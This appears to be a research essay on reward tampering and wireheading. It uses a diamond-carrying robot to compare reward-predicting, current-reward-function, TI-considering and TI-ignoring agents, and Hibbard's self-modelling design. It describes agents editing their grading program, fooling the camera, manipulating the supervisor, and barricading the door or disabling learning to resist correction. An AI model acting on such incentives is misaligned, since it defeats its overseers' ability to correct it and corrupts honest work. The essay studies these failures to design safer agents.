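Byrnes illustrates the gap with the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but he feels more or less neutral when he imagines taking it. Taking it would change what he wants, but reading about it has changed only what he believes. Similarly, the robot could read the grading program, correctly predict that an edit would give it a score of 10, and still assign a low value to the plan to make that edit.

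That protection may end with the first successful edit. The robot would receive a reward of 10 when its value function had predicted almost none, and this large error would make it assign a high value to whatever it had in mind. Some agents may not need that experience. Byrnes's design includes a learned predictor of immediate reward alongside the value function, and if the two disagree while the agent is imagining a run, it can notice and revise one to fit the other. If the reward predictor has generalised well enough to predict a 10 from Program, planning alone could make Program attractive. The cocaine example is good evidence about how people learn, but an engineer could build an agent that learns differently.

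### Timing, priors and the first good predictor

Byrnes gives three reasons why credit might go to something other than the reward signal.

Credit assignment is sensitive to timing. If it favours concepts that were active slightly before the surprise, it would tend to credit "diamond crossing the line" rather than the reward signal, which arrives with the surprise. But a robot that expects reward, thinking "this will get me a 3" while it is still carrying the diamonds, has the reward concept active early enough to receive credit.

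A learning system may also have *priors*, built-in biases about which concepts can get which kind of credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with vomiting. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about taste but not sound. Designers could similarly restrict a value function's inputs. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers a bias towards simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas, which would make an abstract concept such as "my reward signal" less likely to get credit. Unfortunately, in the diamond robot this bias would also favour "ten diamonds in view", which is a simple function of the senses and is what Camera provides.

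The third factor, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", is that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit for it. For example, a child learns that candy brings certain rewards and only years later learns that certain brain signals accompany them. Because candy already predicts the rewards, no prediction error remains to attach value to the signals. Psychologists call a related effect in animal learning *blocking*.

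The weighted sum is *V* = *w*_D *D* + *w*_G *G*, where *D* is the number of diamonds a plan delivers and *G* is the grade it earns. On every honest day *D* and *G* are equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly. If the robot learns about diamonds first, *w*_D rises to 1 and the prediction error disappears, so *w*_G stays at 0 when the robot later forms a concept of its grade. If it had both concepts from the start, the weights would rise together and stop at 0.5 each.

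The rule protects the diamond concept only while that concept predicts the grade well. Each diamond that the camera misses in the dark corner creates an error, and over many errors credit moves towards the concept that predicts the grade exactly. Christiano's point about imperfect graders therefore applies here too. The rule is also less likely to help with language models, since they may have learned about graders before they receive their first reward.

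### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes says an agent has a *weak wireheading drive* if it wants a higher reward signal, all else being equal, and a *strong wireheading drive* if it would do anything to get one. He thinks nearly all people have the weak drive, if wanting to feel good counts, and almost nobody has the strong drive, because people care about other things too.

He calls avoiding the strong drive "trivial and automatic". It requires only that credit assignment has at least once attached positive value to something other than the reward concept. This is convincing under the definition in his earlier essay, where an agent with the strong drive cares only about its reward. Any other desire then rules out the strong drive, as long as later training doesn't erase that desire. The argument is less convincing for an agent that would do anything for reward, because a robot with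 a faint liking for diamonds could still give them all up for a high enough grade.

The weighted sum shows roughly how much the difference matters. Work delivers 3 diamonds for a grade of 3, so its value is 3 for any weights that add up to 1. Program delivers nothing and earns a 10, so its value is 10*w*_G. The robot prefers Program once *w*_G exceeds 0.3, even if most of the credit went to diamonds. If it could write 100 into the program, anything above 3 per cent of the credit would be enough. This result assumes that value rises in proportion to the grade, and a value function that levelled off at high grades would be safer. Still, an agent with only a weak drive for high grades can tamper whenever tampering raises the grade enough.

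Avoiding the weak drive is much harder. Credit assignment would have to keep the reward concept from gaining positive value throughout training, even though the concept becomes active whenever the agent thinks about how well it is doing. Timing and priors can reduce the credit the concept receives, but Byrnes doubts that they can eliminate it. He suggests that designers might have to find the concept in the world model and disconnect it from the value function. He adds that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself into one with a strong drive.

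### Too much learning or too little

The value function starts out random, so it has to learn from rewards before the agent can want anything useful. But if it came to match the rewards perfectly, it would give Program a value of 10, because that is the reward the agent would receive. Byrnes concludes that perfect convergence would lead to wireheading, while too little convergence would leave the agent without the intended goal.

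This follows only if "perfectly" includes cases of tampering. A value function could match every reward the robot has received and still give Program a value of 0, if the robot had never tried Program and its planner had never revised that value in imagination. The danger arises when an agent keeps learning and can explore such cases.

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that an agent that keeps learning its desires from a flawed reward function learns to exploit the flaws, such as by wireheading. An agent that stops learning them keeps whatever desires it had at the time, which may depend on accidents of training. Byrnes worries less about this than about the agent having to apply its concepts to situations unlike any it has met. If the diamond robot learned to value "diamonds" from cut gems, it may have to decide whether a tank of industrial diamond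 dust counts. People settle such cases partly by consulting their own reactions, but a robot that no longer learns its desires from reward has nothing comparable to consult.

Engineers often use *early stopping*, which ends training before a model starts to fit the errors in its data. This would help if agents learned the intended goal before the grader's mistakes. Byrnes doubts that they learn in that order. "Don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated than "don't be misleading", and he expects an agent to learn the first rule sooner, because people show annoyance when they catch someone misleading them. If he is right, the agent learns the wrong goal from the start, and stopping early leaves it with that goal.

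He is more hopeful about blocking only some changes to the agent's desires. He thinks human compassion works partly this way, since people learn the basics of it when others are physically present and don't unlearn them when they are alone. A comparable rule for the robot would update its value function only on days when the supervisor walks into the goal area and counts the diamonds by hand. The robot would then not learn to value holding a picture in front of the camera, though it could still learn that persuading the supervisor leads to reward.

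The agent may also act to prevent changes to its own goals. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them, and a robot that wants diamonds delivered could avoid the grading computer for the same reason. He expects most agents with long-term goals to protect those goals from change. This helps if the robot has learned to want diamonds in the goal area, but a robot that has learned to want pictures of diamonds would also have a reason to resist the training that would correct it.

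## Scoring predicted futures with the reward function the agent has now

Engineers who program a planner themselves can decide how it scores a predicted future, rather than leaving its goals to credit assignment. The reward-predicting agent scores a future by the grade it expects to receive there. A *current-reward-function agent* instead scores the predicted future with the reward function it has now.

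Suppose today is day 1 and the diamond robot's job lasts until day *m*. Let *o*ₜ be the picture the camera will take on day *t*, and let *R*ₜ be the grading program in force on that day. A reward-predicting robot picks the plan with the highest expected value of

*R*₂(*o*₂) + *R*₃(*o*₃) + … + *R*ₘ(*o*ₘ).

A current-reward-function robot picks the plan with the highest expected value of

*R*₁(*o*₂) + *R*₁(*o*₃) + … + *R*₁(*o*ₘ).

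The two robots can share a world model, consider the same plans and predict the same pictures. They differ only in whether they score those predictions with *R*₁ or *R*₂. A plan can change *R*₂, because tomorrow's program is whatever the robot leaves on the grading computer tonight, but it can't change *R*₁, which was already running when the robot made its choice. When the robot chooses again tomorrow, it will use *R*₂ to score all the later days.

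To follow this rule, the planner must be able to run the reward function on events that haven't happened. This is easy when the reward function is a program, since a copy of the diamond counter can score an imagined picture just as it scores a real one. The world model must produce that picture, though, because the program can't read a prediction like "three diamonds by the wall". A human supervisor can't grade thousands of predicted futures. Byrnes's agent couldn't follow the rule as written either, because it can't run its reward function on hypothetical cases.

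### Using a function and mentioning it

Everitt and Hutter think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent tampering with its own reward function. He was designing *Gödel machines*, agents that can rewrite any part of their own source code once they have proved that the rewrite will help. Since the code includes the reward function, such an agent needs a way to judge a new reward function. In work published in 2007, Schmidhuber proposed that the agent evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

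Daniel Dewey arrived at a similar design in 2011 through a criticism of reinforcement learning. He argued that an agent defined as a maximiser of reward can prefer one future to another only because of the rewards they contain. His alternative has a utility function that reads the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and he called an agent that maximises it an *observation-utility maximizer*. (Dewey also considered agents that are unsure which utility function is correct.)

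Demski and Garrabrant explain the advantage of Dewey's design by imagining that designers build a box that issues rewards into the agent. The box could be sophisticated enough to work out what people would want to reward and to punish any attempt to modify it. If the agent's goal is to get high output from the box, it will still try to take control of the box once it understands its situation. The designers could instead run the expected outcomes of the agent's plans through the box, which would then give a low score to the plan to hack it. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this change removes the problem, while a reward-maximising agent works against every other protection one tries.

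They suggest that the underlying mistake may be confusing use with mention. "Diamonds are hard" uses the word "diamonds", while "'Diamonds' has eight letters" only mentions it. A reward-predicting agent tries to get a high output from whatever function is in its utility module. That description mentions the function without using it and would fit any replacement, so the agent can reach its goal by installing a function that always outputs 10. An observation-utility agent uses its current function to compare futures, so what the module will contain tomorrow doesn't affect the comparison.

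Demski and Garrabrant add that this diagnosis doesn't obviously suggest a solution to the wider problem of pointing an agent at human values. It suggests one for the diamond robot because engineers can copy the robot's reward function, which is a program, into the planner. If the robot's goal were "whatever the supervisor wants", nobody could copy the supervisor's wishes into the planner, and the robot would have to refer to them indirectly.

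### The four plans under today's program

The current-reward-function robot predicts the same pictures and the same grades as before, but it scores the plans differently.

| Plan | Predicted picture | Grade the robot would receive | Score from today's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Program | An empty goal area | 10 | 0 |
| Camera | 10 diamonds | 10 | 10 |
| Supervisor | 10 rocks | 10 | 0 |

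The robot knows that editing the program would bring it a grade of 10, but it also predicts that the goal area would be empty, and the current program scores an empty goal area 0. Writing a 10 directly into the memory cell that receives the reward signal also scores 0, for the same reason. The chance of discovery no longer matters for these plans, because even an undetectable edit would score 0. Writing 100 or a million into the program wouldn't help either, because the planner doesn't use the edited program's output.

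Supervisor scores 0 because today's program doesn't count rocks. The robot ignores the fact that the new program would come from the person entitled to change it. It treats a legitimate change of program the same as a break-in, which is a problem when the designers want to correct the program.

The Camera plan still scores 10, because the current reward function counts ten diamonds when it is run on a picture of ten diamonds. If all four plans are available, the robot will therefore choose Camera and deliver nothing. To remove that motive, designers have to change what the reward function reads, because changing which reward function the planner uses leaves the motive in place.

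Most planners can't simulate every day until the end of a job, so they look a short way ahead and rely on a learned value function for the rest. If that value function learns from the grades the robot receives, a single accidental edit could bring back the motive to tamper. Engineers would have to train it on the current program's scores instead. Everitt and Hutter present the design as a principle, and they say an important next step is to turn it into practical, scalable algorithms and test those where tampering is possible.

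### What the robot expects its later self to do

The robot could also carry diamonds all day and edit the program in the evening. Today's program gives it 3 for the day's work whether or not it makes the edit. The edit matters only because it affects what the robot will do from tomorrow, when a different program will choose its plans.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what agents do in this situation under different assumptions about their later selves. Each action in the paper's model has one part that affects the world and another that selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The utility function corresponds to the robot's reward function. The agent can install any utility function at any time. This is more freedom than a real agent would have, so a proof that an agent won't change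 its utility function also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change it.

They define three agents. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the reward function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its current reward function, but plans as if its current policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, will also choose all its later actions. A *realistic* agent also uses its current reward function, but predicts that its later selves will act on whatever function they have by then.

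To see the difference, suppose the diamond robot has ten days of work left and is considering an edit that would make the program output 10 for any picture. After the edit, every plan would score the same, so assume the robot would stand idle.

| Agent | Total if it leaves the program alone | Total if it makes the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 30 | 100 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 30 | 30 | Indifferent |
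| Realistic | 30 | 0 | Leaves it alone |

The theorem about hedonistic agents generalises the first row. Utility in the model lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is a number below 1. An agent that installs a function worth 1 in every situation expects a total of

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*).

No policy can achieve more than that, so installing the function is always optimal. Everitt and colleagues include in this group agents that optimise their reward at each time step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the worst case, such an agent becomes a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to stay in operation so that it keeps receiving utility from its new function. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

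According to the theorem, an ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that act identically in the world and differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no motive to tamper with its reward function, but it also has no reason to be careful with it and may ruin it by accident. Designers get an ignorant agent if they treat the agent as outside its environment and unaffected by its own actions. An agent that knows all about self-modification could still value such policies equally.

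The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every action its later versions take will be at least as good, by the original utility function, as the action the original policy would have chosen. To prove this, suppose the current version acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act badly after some particular observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some positive probability, this flaw lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. Keeping the original policy would avoid the loss, so choosing the flawed successor can't be optimal. The next version must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it.

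The agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as switching to faster code that makes the same choices. Designers don't have to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might have blocked these useful changes. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The theorem applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a later version of the agent might be set to behave badly in situations that its own choices prevent.

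The theorem gives less assurance that the agent does what people want, because success is measured by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance by that measure "nearly tautological". They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, though they would like to relax this assumption.

The paper's chess example shows a further gap. An agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility function is the reward number in the latest message it receives. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 forever. A realistic agent declines, because its future self would stop trying to win and would collect less reward as measured by the original utility function. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem doesn't stop the agent from keeping its utility function and altering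 the chessboard program to report high rewards for lost games.

The same thing could happen to the diamond robot. Suppose its engineers define its reward function as "the number that arrives from the grading computer". If the planner applied that function to every predicted future, Program would score 10, because a 10 would arrive. This robot does score futures with its current reward function, but it has the same motive to edit the grading program as a reward-predicting robot. The engineers have to put the diamond-counting program itself inside the planner. The robot may still have reason to falsify any input that comes from outside the planner, including the camera's images.

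### Drawing the route from action to reward

Everitt and Hutter analyse these agents with *causal influence diagrams*, which let readers check for such gaps by following arrows. A circle stands for something that happens in the world, such as the state of the goal area. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, and a diamond for a quantity it tries to maximise. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dotted arrow runs into a square from something the agent knows when it makes that decision. The probabilities for each circle depend on whatever points to it, and the agent chooses a policy that determines its decision at each square.

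As in the earlier analysis of tampering, the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows, solid or dotted, from a decision to a quantity the agent maximises. If every path from that thing to the agent's reward runs through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, the reading on the robot's battery gauge affects deliveries only through what the robot decides after looking at it, so the robot has a reason to want the reading to be accurate but not to want it to be high.

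For a reward-predicting robot, two of the paths from today's action to tomorrow's grade are

action → goal area → picture → grade

and

action → tomorrow's program → grade.

Honest work uses the first path, while Program and Supervisor use the second. The current-reward-function robot maximises a different quantity, the score that *today's* program gives to tomorrow's picture. An arrow leads to this score from today's program but not from tomorrow's. Because today's program comes before today's action, no path leads from the action to that program. The robot might get a higher score if today's program were different, but it can't go back and change it.

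The diagram also shows why scoring with the current reward function does not prevent Camera. Today's action can change what the lens sees, which changes tomorrow's picture, and the picture still determines the score. Changing the program that reads the picture does not remove any arrow on that path.

One more path goes through the robot's later self:

action → tomorrow's program → tomorrow's action → goal area on day 3 → picture → score.

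Tomorrow's program no longer scores today's plans, but it will determine how the robot behaves tomorrow. If today's robot takes this into account, it may again have a reason to influence the program. This path appears in a realistic agent's diagram but not in an ignorant agent's.

### When the robot plans around an update

The longer path matters when people intend to change the reward function, which they often will because first attempts contain mistakes. In Everitt and Hutter's grid puzzle, the agent begins with weights that wrongly reward rocks, and visiting the user's tile corrects them. An agent that always follows its current weights might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. This self-contradictory behaviour is called *time-inconsistency*. Everitt and Hutter describe two variants of the current-reward-function agent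 that deal with it in opposite ways.

A *TI-considering* agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, accounts for changes to its reward function. It is the realistic agent from 2016, renamed. The algorithm works backwards from the last day. It first finds what the agent would do that day under each reward function it might have by then. It then uses those answers to find the best action for the day before, and so on back to today.

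In the grid puzzle, the TI-considering agent avoids the user's tile and the two tiles that hold the weights, and keeps collecting rocks. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. The agent behaves as he predicted. This behavior would protect a correct reward function from interference, but the function in the puzzle is wrong, and the agent avoids the user's correction.

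The diamond robot might face the same choice with ten working days left. The supervisor plans to change its program at the end of the first day, because the owners now need rocks instead of diamonds. If the robot works normally and lets the supervisor in, it delivers 3 diamonds on the first day and none afterwards, which today's program scores at 3. If it spends the first day barricading the door and then carries diamonds for nine days, the score is 27, so it barricades the door. This robot locks the supervisor out to keep following its original instructions, but that is no better for the supervisor than when the tampering robot did so to keep a forged grade.

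The agent could also resist correction without force. Talking the supervisor out of a planned correction would score well, even though talking the supervisor into counting rocks scored 0 in the table of plans. If the agent can't prevent a change, it might work around it. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a program that plays the board game Go. The program can't modify itself, but it knows that its future self will value moves differently, so it might play weaker moves now to limit its later options. Similarly, the robot could brick up the pile of rocks so that it has to keep carrying diamonds tomorrow.

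Everitt and colleagues list two other changes that a realistic agent may resist or reverse. If the agent is meant to revise its utility function as it learns more about what people want, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. If its designers make it take occasional random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world, it may remove that behavior because random actions usually lower its expected score.

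The claim that the TI-considering agent wants only to preserve its reward function depends on three conditions, and each can fail:

- The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other robots could read the grading program and would help only a robot that counts rocks, the robot would have reason to change its program in order to win their help.
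- It must be *uninformative* about what will happen in the world. If the supervisor's reaction to an altered program would give away where more diamonds are, the robot might alter it to find out.
- It must be *state-based*, meaning that it rewards states of the world and not the presence of a particular reward function. A program that awarded points for being replaced would give the robot an obvious reason to replace it.

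Everitt and Hutter expect that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions. They suggest checking the conditions case by case, and note that it would be easy to overlook them without drawing the diagram.

### When the robot plans as if no update were coming

A *TI-ignoring* agent chooses today's action as if today's reward function would keep guiding all its later actions. This removes the arrow from tomorrow's program to tomorrow's action, which breaks the last path through the program. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to build agents that people can safely interrupt.

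*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes the difference as a choice between two predictions: what will happen if the agent adopts a policy now, including anything that may later change the policy, and what would happen if the agent followed that policy forever. The TI-ignoring agent plans with the second prediction. It can still know the facts, including that the supervisor is coming this evening.

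With ten days left, the TI-ignoring robot plans as if it will carry diamonds every day. It scores normal work at 30 and barricading the door at 27, so it works normally. The supervisor changes the program, and from the second day the robot carries rocks. In the grid puzzle, this variant doesn't avoid the user or touch the weights. When it passes the user, the user corrects its reward function, and it goes on to collect diamonds as intended. But if the user stood in a distant corner, it would have no reason to go there to be corrected.

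This agent has no instrumental goal to change or preserve its reward function if the function is private and state-based. The remaining condition, that the function be uninformative, is unnecessary because the agent plans as if its later selves would never look at their reward functions.

The robot ranks futures in essentially the same way as the ignorant agent from 2016, and it has the same weakness. Because it doesn't care what happens to its program, it won't protect the program from accidents. If the quickest route to the diamonds runs over the grading computer's power cable, the robot has no reason to go around it. The 2016 paper treated this indifference as a fault because the agent might damage itself. In the later work, the indifference also allows a supervisor to make corrections.

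The robot also prepares badly for changes it knows about. Suppose it could spend two days building a ramp and then deliver 5 diamonds a day instead of 3. Over ten days it would deliver 40 diamonds with the ramp and 30 without it, so it starts building. The supervisor changes the program that evening, and the next day the robot has no use for the half-built ramp. A robot that planned for the change could have delivered 3 diamonds on the first day or, if it cared about what its next program would reward, spent that day moving rocks closer to the goal area.

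Everitt and Hutter note that the TI-ignoring agent can have a simpler algorithm, since it doesn't have to predict future reward functions or work backwards through them. But it maximises its score in a future that won't occur if an update arrives, which may restrict how engineers can train it. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available actions will follow, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering.

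Everitt and Hutter leave designers to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. As long as designers still expect to find mistakes in the reward function, the TI-ignoring agent seems safer. It may waste a day on a ramp or break its own grading program, but people can repair that damage because it has no motive to stop them. A TI-considering agent with a faulty reward function has a motive to stop people from fixing that function, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed.

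## Leaving the reward signal out of the agent's model of itself

Scoring predicted futures with today's program removes the robot's motive to edit that program, but the robot still knows that it receives a grade. An agent wants its reward signal only if its world model contains a concept of the signal and credit assignment has attached value to that concept. Designers could try to block either condition, and blocking one would be enough to keep the agent from wanting the signal.

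The approach suits agents that learn their goals from reward. It would be useless for the reward-predicting robot, because its planner ranks plans by predicted grade and could not rank them without that prediction.

### Withholding, excluding and neutralising

"Leaving the reward signal out" can mean three different things, and they protect against different failures.

Engineers can *withhold the signal* from the world model while still sending the reward to the process that trains the value function. A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts about brain-like AI proposed this. The commenter supposed that people are aware of their reward because the brain somehow feeds it into their world model, and that an AI could do without this connection. As long as the AI doesn't read the variables in its own running program, it may never form a variable for its reward, and then it can't want one. The commenter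 called the idea a "hacky patch", warned that it was unstable and didn't want to rely on it. The stable alternative, in the commenter's view, was to write the value function by hand so that the agent needs no separate reward variable.

To withhold the reward signal from the world model, engineers would have to keep it out of the model's training as well as its inputs. Byrnes's design includes a learned predictor of immediate reward, and in some systems the errors of such a predictor also train the world model. That training makes the reward easy to read off from the world model's internal quantities, even though the reward is never an input.

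A stronger aim is to *exclude the concept*, so that no latent variable (a quantity inside the learned world model) represents the reward signal. The commenter hoped that withholding the signal would achieve this. An engineer can check which inputs a world model receives by reading the source code, but it is much harder to check what the model has learned, because its contents are unlabelled and a network can use a fact about itself without storing it in a readable place.

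Designers could also *neutralise the concept*, leaving it in the world model but giving it no value. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests using transparency tools (methods for reading a network's internal quantities) to find "the reward signal itself" in the world model and manually fix its desirability at neutral. His later idea of disconnecting the concept from the value function would have much the same effect. He doesn't describe a procedure for either.

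The weighted sum *V* = *w*_D *D* + *w*_G *G* values a plan by its diamonds *D* and its grade *G*. Neutralising holds *w*_G at 0 throughout training, so the plan Program, with no diamonds and a grade of 10, scores 0, while Work scores 3. Excluding the concept removes *G* from the sum. Withholding only removes one way for the robot to learn *G*.

### When the robot finds out anyway

Suppose the engineers have withheld the reward signal, and the robot rolls past the grading computer while the source code is on the screen. The code counts the diamonds in the camera's picture and sends the total to the robot's training process. The robot's world model learns from whatever the robot sees, including text, so if the robot can read code, it can now calculate its own grade from the picture.

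To exclude the concept, the engineers would have to stop the robot from understanding the code, or find and delete the new concept each time it formed. Neutralising works better here because, on Byrnes's account, reading about a reward doesn't usually make an agent want it. The engineers would therefore have some time to find the new concept before it acquired any value.

The robot could also infer its grade from what training does to it. Under the simple update rule Δ*w* = *α*(*r* − *V*)*x*, an agent that can observe its own weights can work backwards to the reward:

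*r* = *V* + Δ*w*/(*αx*).

Suppose the learning rate *α* is 0.1, the robot delivers 3 diamonds, and its value function predicted a reward of 0. If the weight on diamonds then rises by 0.9, the reward was 0.9/(0.1 × 3) = 3. A real robot wouldn't see its weights this clearly, but it does see its own behaviour. If it pursues diamonds more eagerly after some days than after others, its world model will predict its actions better by representing whatever causes the difference.

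Withholding the signal also doesn't stop the robot from learning about reward through language. A supervisor could supply the concept in one sentence ("the camera program grades you"), and a robot built on a language model may have read thousands of pages about reinforcement learning before it received its first reward.

Neutralising works better than the other two measures in all of these cases, but it has problems too. The grading computer's screen might also display the day's total, and the robot might have a separate concept for the number on the screen. If the engineers lock "my grade" at zero but miss this second concept, credit can go to it instead. On honest days the number on the screen equals the number of diamonds delivered, so a robot that starts with concepts for both will give each a weight of 0.5. Program, which puts a 10 on the screen, then scores 5, while Work scores 3.

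So the engineers have to find every concept that closely tracks the grade, including any the robot forms later. But the number of delivered diamonds also tracks the grade closely, and that is the concept they want the robot to value. A search for concepts that correlate with reward would find this one too, so the engineers need to know what each concept refers to before they can tell which to lock.

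A concept with no value of its own can also be useful as a means, so neutralising removes the desire for reward as such but not motives that depend on what the grade causes. Suppose the supervisor retrains the robot after any day with a grade below 3, and the robot predicts that retraining would make it deliver fewer diamonds. On a day when it can find only 2 diamonds, it has a reason to make the program output a 3. The planner attaches no value to the grade itself and rates the edit highly only because of the diamonds that would follow.

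### When a good predictor reconstructs the missing variable

Withholding the signal would be more attractive if the robot were unlikely to work it out. A rule for choosing between models, which Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, uses to define an ideal learner, helps to say when it will. The learner considers every program that could have generated its history *h* and picks the program *q* with the highest value of

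*P*(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|),

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program produces that history and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's prior probability, so the learner adds a variable only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for its length. If describing the grading process takes *k* more bits, the longer program wins once it makes the observed history more than 2^*k* times as probable as the shorter one does.

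For example, suppose the supervisor visits in the evening after a low grade. A model without a grade variable predicts these visits no better than a coin toss, while a model with one assigns 90 per cent to the right outcome nine times in ten. The model with the variable is longer, but it gains about 0.53 bits an evening on average. If describing the grading process takes 100 bits, the longer model should overtake the shorter one after about 190 evenings, so withholding the signal would have delayed the agent's modelling of its grades by about half a year.

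The delay depends on two things the designers partly control. The first is how much the robot's observations depend on its grade. If they don't depend on it at all, the extra variable never improves a prediction, and the robot keeps the shorter model however long it runs. A chess program that sees only the board is close to this case. A robot that keeps learning can observe the effects of its grades, because they change its later actions and it sees those actions. Designers could weaken this link by finishing all training before the robot starts work, although a robot that has read about its training could still work out what happened.

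The other is how much of the grading process the robot already represents. To carry diamonds well, it needs to recognise them, count them and know where the goal area is. The grading rule is "count the diamonds in the picture", so the robot needs to learn very little more to represent it. The diamond count is probably in the robot's world model before the robot has any idea that somebody uses it as a grade. The robot still has to discover that the count determines how training will change it.

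No real network follows Hibbard's rule exactly. A small network may lack the capacity for the longer model, and a large one may spread the information over many quantities instead of forming a single variable an engineer could identify. Still, the rule suggests that keeping the reward signal out of the robot's model becomes less reliable as the robot gathers more data and gets better at prediction.

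### What the robot loses by not knowing

A robot with no concept of its grade would also be worse at noticing and correcting errors. Suppose a loose cable turns a grade of 3 into a 0. A robot that can represent its grade can notice that the 0 doesn't match the day's work and report a fault. If it lacks the concept, training goes ahead with the wrong grade. If the weight on diamonds was 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one such day cuts the weight to 0.1, and the robot would lose most of its interest in diamonds without being able to represent why.

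Such an agent also couldn't protect its goals from an accident. Turner's raspberry-eating agent stays out of the maze because it foresees how the reward inside would change it. A robot that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to avoid bumping into the grading computer, and one accidental edit to its reward could teach it to value making more.

Some of the knowledge an agent loses when its self-model omits the reward signal is dangerous. Byrnes expects that an agent that knows about the process that edits its desires will, by default, sabotage that process. Keeping the agent unaware of its situation would remove that motive. Byrnes mentions this option but finds it less promising than getting the agent to like and endorse the process. He suggests that engineers with good enough transparency tools could find the agent's concept of the process continuing undisturbed and set its desirability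 very high. But an agent can't want people to keep correcting it if its world model has no concept of correction.

Neutralising only the reward concept avoids most of these problems. The robot could still report a broken cable and value the supervisor's corrections, as long as its designers had given it other reasons to do so.

### Hibbard's agent, which predicts its own values

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted an agent to have the knowledge that exclusion would remove, because he was concerned with self-improvement. An ideal agent computes the value of a history as its utility now plus the discounted value of the best action that could follow, and so on to the end of its future. A real agent can only approximate this calculation. It should be able to predict that a faster computer would help, but it can't use its present computer to run the faster one's calculations.

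Hibbard proposed that the agent learn from its own record how well it performs. He compared this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with the number of moves they search ahead. Anyone who knows that relationship can predict how well an improved program will play before it exists.

The agent begins by looking back. At time *t* it takes each earlier step *i* and works out the value of what followed from the utilities *u* it has computed since:

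(*u*ᵢ + *γu*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *γ*^(*t*−*i*) *u*ₜ) / (1 − *γ*^(*t*−*i*+1)).

Here *γ* is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The division makes stretches of different lengths comparable. For example, if the utility is always *u*, the result is *u*/(1 − *γ*) no matter how many steps the stretch covers.

The agent then pairs each of these values with the observation it made at the same step and looks for the most probable program that explains the combined record. This program models the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent computes its values. To choose an action, the agent uses the program to predict the value that would follow each action available now, and takes the one with the highest predicted value. It doesn't plan further ahead, so Hibbard doesn't need to assume what form the agent will have later. If past upgrades led to higher values for this agent or others it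 has watched, the program can predict that another upgrade will too.

Instead of a camera program, Hibbard's agent uses its world model to simulate people. The simulated people picture a history and assign it a value, and the agent combines these values into the utility. This raises the question of which people should judge, because people change, partly because of what the agent does.

Hibbard considers using people as they were just before each action. The agent's model then learns how human values develop over time, as he wants. But making people easier to please raises the values that the agent records for later steps, so the agent has an incentive to do this. The Supervisor plan does it to one person, but Hibbard's agent might do it to everyone, or create new people who are easier to please.

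Hibbard also considers having the same people judge the whole record at each decision, with more recent people replacing them over time. The model then gets no examples in which changing people raised the values, so it doesn't learn to change them. But the agent now chooses actions by one set of judges' values while its own definition keeps replacing those judges. He expects that it might edit its definition to stop the replacement. A current-reward-function robot that takes future updates into account has the same reason to lock out the supervisor.

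His solution keeps the judges from just before each action and adds a penalty. The agent takes the stretch of history that followed an action and has two sets of people value it, those from before the action and those from some time after. The history is the same in both cases, so Hibbard attributes any difference to a change in the people:

*δ* = value according to people after the action − value according to people before it.

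If *δ* is above 0, the action gets a value of 0.

Suppose the robot talks to the supervisor on Monday and then brings in 3 diamonds and 7 rocks over the week. Under his judgement from before the conversation, the supervisor would count only the diamonds and value the week at 3. Afterwards he counts the rocks too and values it at 10. The two values differ by 7, so the conversation gets a value of 0. If the supervisor's judgement had stayed the same, the agent would have recorded a 3.

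People can judge a history again at many later times, so Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The first and strictest fails an action if any later judgement is higher than the original. The second fails it if the average difference between the later judgements and the original is positive, and the third gives more weight to later differences to catch a rising trend. If the differences at three successive times are −6, −2 and 7, the action passes the second version, because the average is slightly negative, and fails the other two. The second version would therefore pass an action that makes people harder to please at first and easier to please later.

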